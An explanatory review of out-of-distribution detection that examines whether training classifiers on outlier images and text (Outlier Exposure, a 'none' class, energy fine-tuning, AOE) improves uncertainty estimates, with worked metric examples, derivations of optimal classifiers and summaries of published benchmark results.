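# Whether explicit out-of-distribution training improves uncertainty estimation in neural networks

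## What do out-of-distribution inputs, epistemic uncertainty and explicit training mean?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its last step, the softmax function, makes those probabilities positive and ensures they sum to one. A network trained to tell cats from dogs therefore divides its probability between "cat" and "dog" for any photograph, including one of an aeroplane, and the split need not be even. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may confidently label the aeroplane a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that separate the two, although an aeroplane looks like neither.

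Ordinary training never penalises this mistake. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training photographs. None of those photographs show aeroplanes, so the network's outputs on aeroplanes could change without affecting the loss, as long as its outputs on the training cats and dogs stayed the same. More photographs of cats and dogs would not fix this. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, observe that even unlimited data from the training domain does not teach a network the right predictions outside it. The failure also appears with much cruder inputs than aeroplanes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed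 random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

The obvious remedy is to collect or generate pictures of things that are neither cats nor dogs and train the network to be uncertain about them. The worry is that a finite set of pictures can't include everything that is neither a cat nor a dog.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that the network's training is meant to cover, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. The distinction depends on an input's source, so a photo of a very odd-looking cat from the usual source is still ID, even if an anomaly detector would flag it.

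Neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe novelty detection, which has one known class; open-set recognition, which has several; and anomaly detection, where the training data may already contain a few abnormal examples. They also note that researchers in different fields separately introduced training on outliers as a new idea.

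A semantic shift introduces classes for which the network has no label, such as the aeroplane. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but leaves their correct labels valid, such as when a photograph of a cat is blurred or the cat is drawn as a cartoon. We usually want the network to still answer "cat" for the cartoon, whereas none of its available answers is correct for the aeroplane. A training method that makes a network uncertain about everything unfamiliar treats both cases the same way.

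OOD inputs also range from near-OOD, which closely resemble the ID data, to far-OOD, which plainly differ from it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate both using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as the ID data. Photographs of other classes from the related dataset CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD. They expect near-OOD inputs to be harder to detect and more dangerous, as when a diagnostic system meets a new disease and confidently classifies it as a known one. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class "pickup truck", but labelling a pickup as CIFAR-10's "truck" would not be much of an error.

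### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that people disagree about which animal it shows. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it.

To put numbers on the two, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes it is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. Take M networks trained on the same data, the members of an ensemble. Let pₘ be the class probabilities that member m gives for some input, and p̄ the average over the members. Then

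H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I(y; θ)

The left-hand side is the total predictive entropy. On the right, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric term, and the mutual information between the label y and the parameters θ is the epistemic term. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) gives an early statement of this for Bayesian networks, where θ ranges over all plausible settings of the weights. The members of an ensemble serve as a small sample of those settings. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we knew the parameters. In practice, we compute it for an ensemble by subtracting the average of the members' entropies from the entropy of the average prediction, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep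 learning* (2026) explains.

Suppose two networks both give 50% cat and 50% dog. Their average is 50/50, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is also 1 bit, and subtracting this from the total gives a mutual information of zero. Now suppose one network gives 90% cat and the other 90% dog. The average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only about 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. The averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish these cases. When training with outliers, a loss that pushes every member towards 50/50 on aeroplanes produces the first case, in which the total uncertainty is high but none of it is epistemic by this measure.

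The decomposition is standard but has been criticized. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) calls the entropy of the averaged prediction the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty, but mentions objections that it lacks properties expected of such a measure.

A more recent paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), challenges the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. It constructs a case in which all the training data are at x = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at x = 1. The mutual information about the label at x = 1 is one full bit, so the uncertainty there counts as epistemic by that measure. More data from x = 0 never reduces it, but a single label from x = 1 removes it entirely. The definition therefore needs to specify where the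 additional data come from. The example is deliberately extreme, and the paper shows that if even a small fraction of the training data comes from x = 1, the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, though very slowly when the fraction is tiny. OOD inputs are usually close to the extreme case, because the training data contain few or no examples like them.

### Explicit and implicit methods

An explicit method adds a term to the training loss for inputs outside the ID data. These training outliers are a finite set of real or synthetic examples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced Outlier Exposure (OE), in which the extra term trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on the outliers. Another option is to add a none class as an extra output and train the classifier to assign every outlier to it, so the cat-dog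 classifier becomes a classifier of cats, dogs and everything else.

An implicit method trains only on ID data and relies on the model's design, or on how predictions are computed from it, to produce uncertainty on OOD inputs. Four types are most relevant to this question.

- **Softmax confidence** takes an ordinary trained classifier and uses its largest class probability as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline: the lower the probability, the more suspicious the input.
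- **Deep ensembles** consist of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately, usually on the same data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, average their predictions and recommend five networks as a default.
- **Bayesian networks** begin with a prior distribution over the weights, update it on the training data, and average predictions over the resulting posterior distribution. The exact computation is out of reach for neural networks, so every practical version is an approximation, and its quality also depends on whether the prior was sensible.
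- **Distance-aware networks** aim to make uncertainty grow with an input's distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues constrain the hidden layers so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs, and replace the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises away from the data.

The full method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues is a borderline case between implicit and explicit training, because it includes an optional loss on adversarial examples, which are training images with a tiny perturbation chosen to increase the loss. These images differ only slightly from the original data and keep their original labels, and the loss doesn't train the network to be uncertain about them, so it makes sense to count the method as implicit.

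Implicit methods don't require users to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. They rely on uncertainty rising for those inputs without explicit training, and there is little reason to expect that in an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues explain that such a classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between the classes. An aeroplane may lie far from the cat-dog boundary, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident about it.

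### What a fair test requires

A network trained to be uncertain about a set of images will tend to be uncertain about those images, so testing it on them proves little. A fair test uses separate test outliers, which come from sources absent from the training outliers and are used only for evaluation, not for tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier term using a separate set of validation outliers, and did not adjust it for each test set. They note that some earlier methods tuned their settings on samples from the test distributions, and they do not compare their results directly with those methods.

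Keeping the data sources separate takes some care. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web collection, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on outliers from the photograph collection OpenImages. They also report results on held-out OpenImages pictures, but exclude them from the average because the network was trained on outliers from that source. A test set must also actually be OOD, so the same group dropped a set of celebrity faces when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, which has classes for men and women. Using separate sources still doesn't guarantee that the training and test outliers are different kinds of images, since a collection scraped from the whole web may well contain scenes and textures like those in the test sets even if they have no images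 in common.

### Three metrics

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far the network's internal features for them were from those for the training classes. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the AUROC was 53.7%, just above chance.

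An AUROC score is specific to the pair of datasets used to compute it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that the score depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the type of shift under test, whether semantic or covariate, near or far. It also doesn't reflect how common OOD inputs are in use.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where 95% of positives are found. Unfortunately, papers disagree about which inputs are the positives. Imagine a detector that sorts 100 OOD images and 100 ID images into bands of suspicion:

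| OOD score | OOD images | ID images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 35 | 15 |
| Low | 5 | 80 |

Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives. Catching 95 of the 100 OOD images means flagging the high and middle bands, which also flags 20 ID images, so FPR95 is 20%. Bitterwolf and colleagues count ID inputs as positives and use a score that is high for them. Accepting 95 of the 100 ID images means accepting the middle and low bands, which lets 40 OOD images through, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 40%. FPR95 figures from the two groups therefore cannot be compared directly, even when both concern CIFAR-10 and Outlier Exposure. Li and colleagues also count ID inputs as positives. AUROC does not have this problem, because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, it is the same whichever class is positive, provided that one reverses the sign of the score when switching classes.

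When OOD inputs are rare, even a detector with a respectable FPR95 can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 20%, as Hendrycks defines it, raises about 200 false alarms for each OOD input.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a network assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 50 photographs and is right on 40, then assigns 60% confidence on another 50 and is right on 30. The gaps are 10 and 0 points, so the ECE is 5 points. A useless classifier can still have a low ECE. Liu and colleagues mention a predictor that ignores its input and predicts from the overall label frequencies. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it would assign 50% confidence every time and be right half the time, giving an ECE of 0.

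### What "better uncertainty" can mean

A method said to improve a network's uncertainty estimates may help the network detect OOD inputs, state calibrated confidence, or estimate epistemic uncertainty correctly. It can do one of these without doing the others.

Detection only requires the scores to be in the right order, so a poorly calibrated classifier can still detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, which contains no digits. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so ranking inputs by confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

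Calibration concerns the probability values themselves. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured calibration and behaviour on unknown inputs separately, and the aeroplane example shows why. Neither "cat" nor "dog" is right, so the classifier's accuracy on aeroplanes is zero, but its confidence, the larger of the two probabilities, is at least 50%. An even split therefore still leaves a gap of 50 points between confidence and accuracy, so a calibration figure means little unless one knows whether the test data included OOD inputs. The even split is still arguably the best available answer. Liu and colleagues prove that if the true labels outside the training domain could be anything, uniform probabilities there minimise the worst-case Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. Their result assumes that one can tell which inputs lie outside the training domain, which is the detection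 problem.

Correct epistemic uncertainty is the hardest of the three to test. According to *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, the common practice is to use OOD detection as a proxy, on the reasoning that an input from an unfamiliar distribution is the prototypical case of ignorance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds for doubting this proxy. It defines epistemic uncertainty as regret, the amount by which a predictor's error at an input exceeds the error of the best possible predictor there. For a Bayesian model under the logarithmic loss, the mutual information equals the expected regret. The ideal score for OOD detection is instead the ratio of the input's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the ID distribution, which does not depend on labels.

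Experiments also show the difference. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and so provides a reference for the ideal prediction. They ranked the methods by how well they identified regret and, separately, by how well they detected OOD images. Under the logarithmic loss, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With other losses the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.53, and on a dataset of faces with age estimates it reached 0.64 for near-OOD images, so the proxy can have some value. The experiment measures regret only on ID images, because those are the images with a human reference. This limit is hard to avoid, because people can't supply correct label proportions for an image that belongs to none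 of the classes, such as an aeroplane when the classes are "cat" and "dog".

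## What does a network learn when it is trained on outliers?

Explicit methods differ in what they train the network to output for an outlier. With any of the common choices, though, a network that minimises the loss learns to estimate much the same thing, which is how likely an input is to have come from the ID data rather than from the particular outliers in the training set.

### Three objectives

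Outlier Exposure keeps the classifier's K outputs. In the version that Hendrycks and colleagues use for classifiers, training minimises

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x)]

where fₖ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class k. The E_ID term is the ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over labelled ID images. The E_out term is an average over the training outliers of the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction. With two classes and natural logarithms, this penalty is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, 1.20 for 90/10 and 2.31 for 99/1, so it grows with the network's confidence, whichever class the network favours.

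The weight λ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which barely changed classification accuracy. They mostly took a trained classifier and trained it further with both terms, for ten passes through the image data or two through the text data. They found that using both terms from the start could work even better.

A network with a "none" class is trained with ordinary cross-entropy to give every outlier the label K+1. In the cat-dog classifier, the target for an aeroplane is then 100% "none", whereas the Outlier Exposure target is 50% cat and 50% dog.

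Energy-based fine-tuning uses information that the softmax function discards. The network's raw outputs, called logits, can all rise by the same amount without changing the class probabilities. Logits of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The energy,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(logitₖ(x)),

does change, from about −2.1 to −12.1. Training keeps the usual cross-entropy on ID images and adds two squared penalties, one on ID images whose energy is above a threshold m_in and one on outliers whose energy is below a higher threshold m_out. The network can therefore learn to give outliers a high energy without changing its class probabilities at all.

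### The optimal classifier under Outlier Exposure

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each objective would produce if the network could reach the minimum of the expected loss. Suppose that a share p(i) of the training inputs are ID and a share p(o) are outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular input x is ID is

p(i|x) = p(x|i)p(i) / [p(x|i)p(i) + p(x|o)p(o)]

where p(x|i) and p(x|o) are the densities of the two distributions at x. The weight λ plays the role of p(o)/p(i), so λ = 1 treats the two kinds of input as equally common, and λ = 0.5 assumes two ID images for every outlier.

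Now fix an input x. With probability p(i|x) it is an ID image, whose label follows the true class probabilities p(y|x,i). Otherwise it is an outlier with a uniform target. Up to a constant factor, the expected Outlier Exposure loss at x is

−p(i|x) Σₖ p(k|x,i) log fₖ − (1 − p(i|x)) Σₖ (1/K) log fₖ

Collecting the terms turns this into −Σₖ tₖ log fₖ, with

tₖ = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

The tₖ are positive and sum to one, so this is a cross-entropy with target t, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the target. The optimal classifier therefore predicts

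p(i|x) p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

which is a blend of the ordinary class probabilities and the uniform distribution, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID.

Suppose a ten-class classifier receives an input that has a 20% chance of being in-distribution (ID). If the input is ID, its most likely class has a probability of 0.95. The optimal confidence is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8/10 = 0.27, whereas a classifier that had learned only the ID class probabilities would give 0.95.

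Suppose an input has probability p(i|x) = 0.2 of being in-distribution, and its top class has probability 0.95 if it is. With a none class, the optimal network gives the top class 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and the none class 0.80. With the energy loss, the top class keeps its 0.95, and the optimal energy is the weighted average p(i|x)·m_in + (1 − p(i|x))·m_out, which is one fifth of the way from m_out to m_in. The optimum for Outlier Exposure also depends on p(i|x), but mixes it with the class probabilities, so only the none class and the energy give p(i|x) directly.

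These statements apply in the limit of perfect training. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that a real network may approach the optimum arbitrarily slowly and that each method may have its own biases, so they also compared the methods experimentally.

### Three ways to score an input

To detect OOD inputs, one has to turn the network's outputs into a single score. Bitterwolf and colleagues define three, all of them higher for inputs that look more like ID data:

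- s1 = p(i|x), the output of an ideal discriminator, a network that only has to tell ID images from outliers. The negative energy, −E(x), ranks inputs in the same order, as does one minus the none-class probability.
- s2 = p(i|x) · maxₖ p(k|x,i), the highest probability among the real classes in a network with a none class.
- s3 = p(i|x) · maxₖ p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K, the confidence of an Outlier Exposure classifier.

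If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is the best possible score. The other two scores also reflect how well the input fits one of the known classes, so they depend less on the choice of training outliers.

The scores s2 and s3 look almost identical, but they can disagree. Consider two inputs to a ten-class classifier:

| Input | Probability of being ID | Top class probability if ID | s1 | s2 | s3 |
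|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Both s1 and s2 rank A as more in-distribution, while s3 ranks B higher. Rewriting s3 as p(i|x) · (maxₖ p(k|x,i) − 1/K) + 1/K shows why. Subtracting 1/K reduces the product much more for A than for B, because A's top class probability is not far above the 0.1 that guessing would give. The gap between s2 and s3 is at most 1/K, so it matters less as the number of classes grows.

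Bitterwolf and colleagues also construct a case in which s3 fails. A classifier has to name the issuing country from a photograph of one side of a one-euro coin. One side has a national design and the other is the same for every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of the common side is a probability of 1/K for each country. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure sets the same target for them, so even an ideal classifier's output cannot separate a poker chip from half of the genuine coin photographs. A none class separates them easily, because the common side is recognizable as part of a coin.

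The uncertainty about the common side is aleatoric, since more photographs of it would never reveal the country. An Outlier Exposure classifier responds to this ambiguity in the same way as it does to an unfamiliar object such as a poker chip, so a user can't distinguish the two from its confidence alone. A none class at least separates them. Partly because of this example, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when one doesn't know what outliers to expect. They recommend computing it from either a none class or a classifier and a discriminator that share a network. They leave open whether s2 is fundamentally worse than s3 in some cases.

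### How the objectives compare in practice

The same group tested the objectives in five settings. In four of them, the ID data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the training outliers came from OpenImages or 80 Million Tiny Images. The fifth used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with nine broad animal classes as ID data and the rest as outliers. For the OpenImages comparison, the Outlier Exposure, none-class and discriminator models had the same architecture, training schedule and image augmentation, so that any differences would come from the objective alone.

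Averaged over the five settings, and with ID inputs as the positives, the plain classifier had an FPR95 of 60.8%. The outlier-trained methods all came out between 18% and 20%:

| Method | Score | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | confidence | 60.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 19.5% |
| None class | s1 | 19.3% |
| None class | s2 | 19.6% |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 18.9% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s2 | 18.4% |

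The average leaves out energy-based fine-tuning, but its mean FPR95 over the four CIFAR settings works out to 24.1%, compared with 23.3% for Outlier Exposure and 66.9% for the plain classifier. No method was best in every setting. For example, with OpenImages outliers, the none class did better with s2 than with s1 on CIFAR-10 (16.5% against 18.8%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (33.3% against 31.1%).

Some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the OpenImages experiment five times with CIFAR-100, the none class with s2 averaged 35.5% (standard deviation 2.1 points) and Outlier Exposure averaged 35.2% (standard deviation 0.8 points).

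Hendrycks and colleagues reported earlier that a reject class was less competitive than ordinary class outputs, even with Outlier Exposure. The later comparison suggests that this is not a general weakness of reject classes. With a good set of outliers, the choice between these losses seems to matter little.

The weight λ can matter more. With OpenImages outliers, Outlier Exposure's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 stayed between 14% and 16% as λ varied from 0.1 to 2. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 52% at λ = 0.1 to 35% at λ = 1 and 33% at λ = 2. In theory, λ only changes the assumed share of outliers, which can alter the ranking by s3 but not by s1. These networks used s3, so the change in assumed share could explain part of the effect, but a very small weight may also train the network too little on outliers.

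### What shared features add

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two separate networks, a discriminator and a classifier, with a single network that has K class outputs and one discriminator output. In the single network, the two losses act on different outputs and interact only through the shared layers below, which compute the internal features.

With OpenImages outliers, sharing reduced the mean FPR95 of the combined score s3 from 21.4% to 16.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.9% to 33.1% on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit came through the discriminator. Pairing the shared discriminator with an ordinary, separately trained classifier gave nearly the same results as the fully shared model, 16.0% and 33.4%.

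Sharing also changed the classifier. Its own outputs were trained only with standard cross-entropy on ID images, yet on CIFAR-10 the FPR95 of its confidence fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. Features that help to recognise outliers therefore made the classifier less confident about them. The effect is less reliable on CIFAR-100, where a single run showed almost no improvement (67.2% against 67.6% for the plain classifier), while five runs averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of nearly seven points.

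A discriminator can also be trained on ID images without class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the labels from 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Standard Outlier Exposure could use only the remaining tenth and had a mean FPR95 of 86.4%, while the shared discriminator could use every image and reached 28.4%.

### Why the outlier sample matters

The formula for p(i|x) contains p(x|o), the density of the training outliers, so the quantity that the network estimates depends on the choice of outliers as well as on the input and the ID data. Suppose a cat-dog classifier receives a photograph of a wolf, which has some small density d under the ID data. If the outliers come from a web collection with many animals, the photograph's density among them might be 4d, and with λ = 1 the ideal p(i|x) is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the outliers are all pictures of furniture, the density might be 0.01d,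 and the ideal p(i|x) is about 0.99. Both values are correct for their training sets, but only the first is useful for rejecting wolves.

For inputs that neither distribution produces, p(i|x) is zero divided by zero. The loss doesn't constrain the network's output there, so its prediction depends only on how it generalises. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise using outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. In theory this makes the score well defined everywhere, but a finite sample of images still leaves almost all of that space empty.

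The network may also learn an unintended distinction. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that if the ID images and outliers were resized with different interpolation methods, a discriminator could reach 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and learn nothing useful about other outliers.

Including the class probabilities in the score can partly compensate for a poor choice of outliers. When the same group used only pictures of house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-10, the shared discriminator's own output had a mean AUROC of 58.5% on other test sets. Combining it with the classifier's confidence through s2 raised the mean to 90.2%. The FPR95 results were less consistent. With a none class, s2 had a better AUROC than s1 on CIFAR-10 but a worse FPR95 (63.0% against 54.3%).

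The dependence on outliers also helps explain a puzzling failure of density estimation. A density model learns p(x|i) from ID images alone, and it seems natural to flag inputs to which it assigns a low density. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a discriminator with an unhelpful set of outliers. Uniform noise, in which every pixel is an independent random value, has a density of 1 everywhere if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ideal discriminator between ID images and such noise outputs

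p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ)

When the training outliers are uniform noise, the probability that an input x is in-distribution rises whenever the in-distribution density p(x|i) rises, so the discriminator and the density model rank all inputs in the same order. A network needs to learn very little about cats to tell them from television static, and there is no reason to expect that network to tell cats from aeroplanes.

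In experiments on CIFAR-10, two standard density models and a discriminator trained against noise all separated the dataset's images from uniform noise perfectly. On seven other test sets, the density models had average AUROCs of 57% and 58%, and the discriminator averaged 46%, all close to chance. Their results differed on individual test sets, even though all three would ideally rank images the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these differences to chance. Uniform noise almost never produces anything like a real photograph, so training against it gives a model very little information about how to rank one photograph against another.

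If the problem is the implicit choice of noise as the outlier distribution, training on real outliers should help, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it does. They fine-tuned a density model of CIFAR-10 with a loss that penalises the model unless it assigns an outlier a lower likelihood than an ID image by a set margin. This raised the mean AUROC over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%. The model's output is no longer a pure density estimate after this training, because it also reflects the contrast with the outliers.

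### Is the uniform target too strong?

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outliers should not all have the same uniform target. In its example, a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks trains on a school bus as an outlier. The bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, but the uniform target trains the network to give all three classes the same probability. The paper calls this effect over-softening. The effect is visible in the gradient, since each step towards the uniform target reduces the gap between any two logits by an amount proportional to the gap between their probabilities.

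Their theoretical case that over-softening harms detection is weaker. They measure separation as the average confidence on ID images minus the average confidence on outliers, derive an upper bound on it, and interpret the bound as showing that too much softening reduces separation. But over the range assumed in the proof, ignoring an unspecified remainder and holding the variance fixed, the bound is largest when the gap between the top two logits on outliers is zero. This is expected because the largest of K probabilities can't be below 1/K, and a uniform prediction reaches that minimum. A softer target therefore can't reduce confidence on the training outliers any further. If it helps, it must improve predictions on ID images or on other outliers, perhaps through better features.

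Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) builds each outlier's target from the network's own prediction. It flattens the predicted probabilities, while keeping their order, by dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying the softmax function. If the logits for the school bus are 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 2 for truck, the network's prediction is 79% truck and 11% for each animal. With T = 2, the target becomes 58% truck and 21% for each animal, whereas the uniform target would be 33% each. The network also learns T during training, under a loss that pulls the softened target towards uniform and the network's prediction towards the softened target.

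Wan and colleagues tested AOE on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using a small network called ResNet-18. The FPR95 figures below, which count ID inputs as positives, are for the variant that learns the temperature and the network's weights together:

| ID data | Near-OOD, OE | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
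| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The paper's abstract gives slightly larger ones, including 9.1 points for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, because it reports the better of two training variants in each setting. Most of that gain comes from one test set, house numbers, where the joint variant reduced the FPR95 from 51.8% to 24.7%. On the other three far-OOD sets, it reduced the FPR95 by 1.6 to 3.8 points.

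The near-OOD average for CIFAR-100 also needs careful interpretation because it combines results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The FPR95 is about 60% on CIFAR-10 with either method, but below 1% on the Tiny ImageNet images. Those images come from the same source as the training outliers, though from different classes.

A control experiment raises doubts about whether softened targets help because they encode similarity to known classes. Wan and colleagues replaced the softened targets with random soft labels, which contain no information about whether a bus looks like a truck. On CIFAR-100, the far-OOD FPR95 still fell from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half the joint variant's improvement. On CIFAR-10, random soft labels made far-OOD detection slightly worse, so similarity to known classes may well be useful there.

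The choice of network had a larger effect than the softer targets. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 with AOE had a far-OOD FPR95 of 46.1%, while a WideResNet with ordinary Outlier Exposure had 36.3%. Switching the WideResNet to AOE lowered its FPR95 only to 35.0%. Wan and colleagues expect AOE's advantage to shrink when the training outliers look nothing like the ID classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform.

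## Do networks then recognise kinds of outlier they never saw?

The loss does not constrain a network's output on inputs that resemble neither the ID data nor the training outliers, so only experiments can show how well the network detects them. Networks trained on outliers usually detect unfamiliar kinds of image much better than ordinary networks do. But the improvement is often small or absent for images that look more like the ID data than like the training outliers.

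### The original experiments

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure on five image classifiers, each with a different ID dataset: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). They measured how well each ordinary classifier's confidence separated ID images from test outliers, fine-tuned a copy with Outlier Exposure, and measured again. For the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, they took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The other two classifiers needed larger images, so the group used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed every image that was also in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet.

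Each classifier was then tested on eight or nine sets of outliers, such as random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, scenes and objects from related datasets. The results are averages over ten runs. OOD inputs are the positives here, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| ID data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
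| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Outlier Exposure helped more than one type of network. With a different architecture, it lowered the FPR95 from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 25.0% on Tiny ImageNet. For a network with a separate output that estimates its own confidence, it lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 38.7% to 20.8%.

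The house-number classifier clearly improved at detecting a kind of outlier it hadn't seen in training. Its training outliers were natural photographs, but its test outliers included emojis and other icons. To catch 95% of the icons, the original classifier had to flag 114 of every 1,000 house numbers by mistake. After Outlier Exposure, it flagged 3. Photographed letters gave a similar result, with false alarms falling from 64 to 1 in 1,000. However, the task was already easy, since the original classifier separated icons from house numbers with an AUROC of 96.4%. House numbers look much alike, so a network can probably learn narrow criteria for recognising them, which an emoji doesn't meet.

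The averages for the CIFAR classifiers also look better than the results on photographs alone, because three of the eight test sets were synthetic noise or blobs, which the fine-tuned classifiers detected fairly easily. Without those three sets, fine-tuning still reduced the mean FPR95 from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. However, the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifier would flag more than half of its ID images to catch 95% of the outliers.

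### The same experiment on text

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the experiment with three text classifiers, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic, questions by type and film reviews by sentiment. The training outliers were sentences from Wikipedia, and the test outliers included restaurant reviews, picture captions, emails and weblogs. They measured FPR90, the false alarm rate when the detector catches 90% of the outliers. Outlier training lowered it from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews.

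The network may have achieved its near-perfect result for questions just by learning to tell questions from statements, since nearly all Wikipedia sentences and most of the test outliers are statements.

One of the test sets for the film-review classifier was IMDB, another collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The classifier's labels still apply to those reviews, so this is a covariate shift, but uncertainty about them counted as a success. The FPR90 on IMDB fell from 83.1% to 32.6%, but someone who wanted to classify film reviews would probably prefer the classifier to keep working on IMDB.

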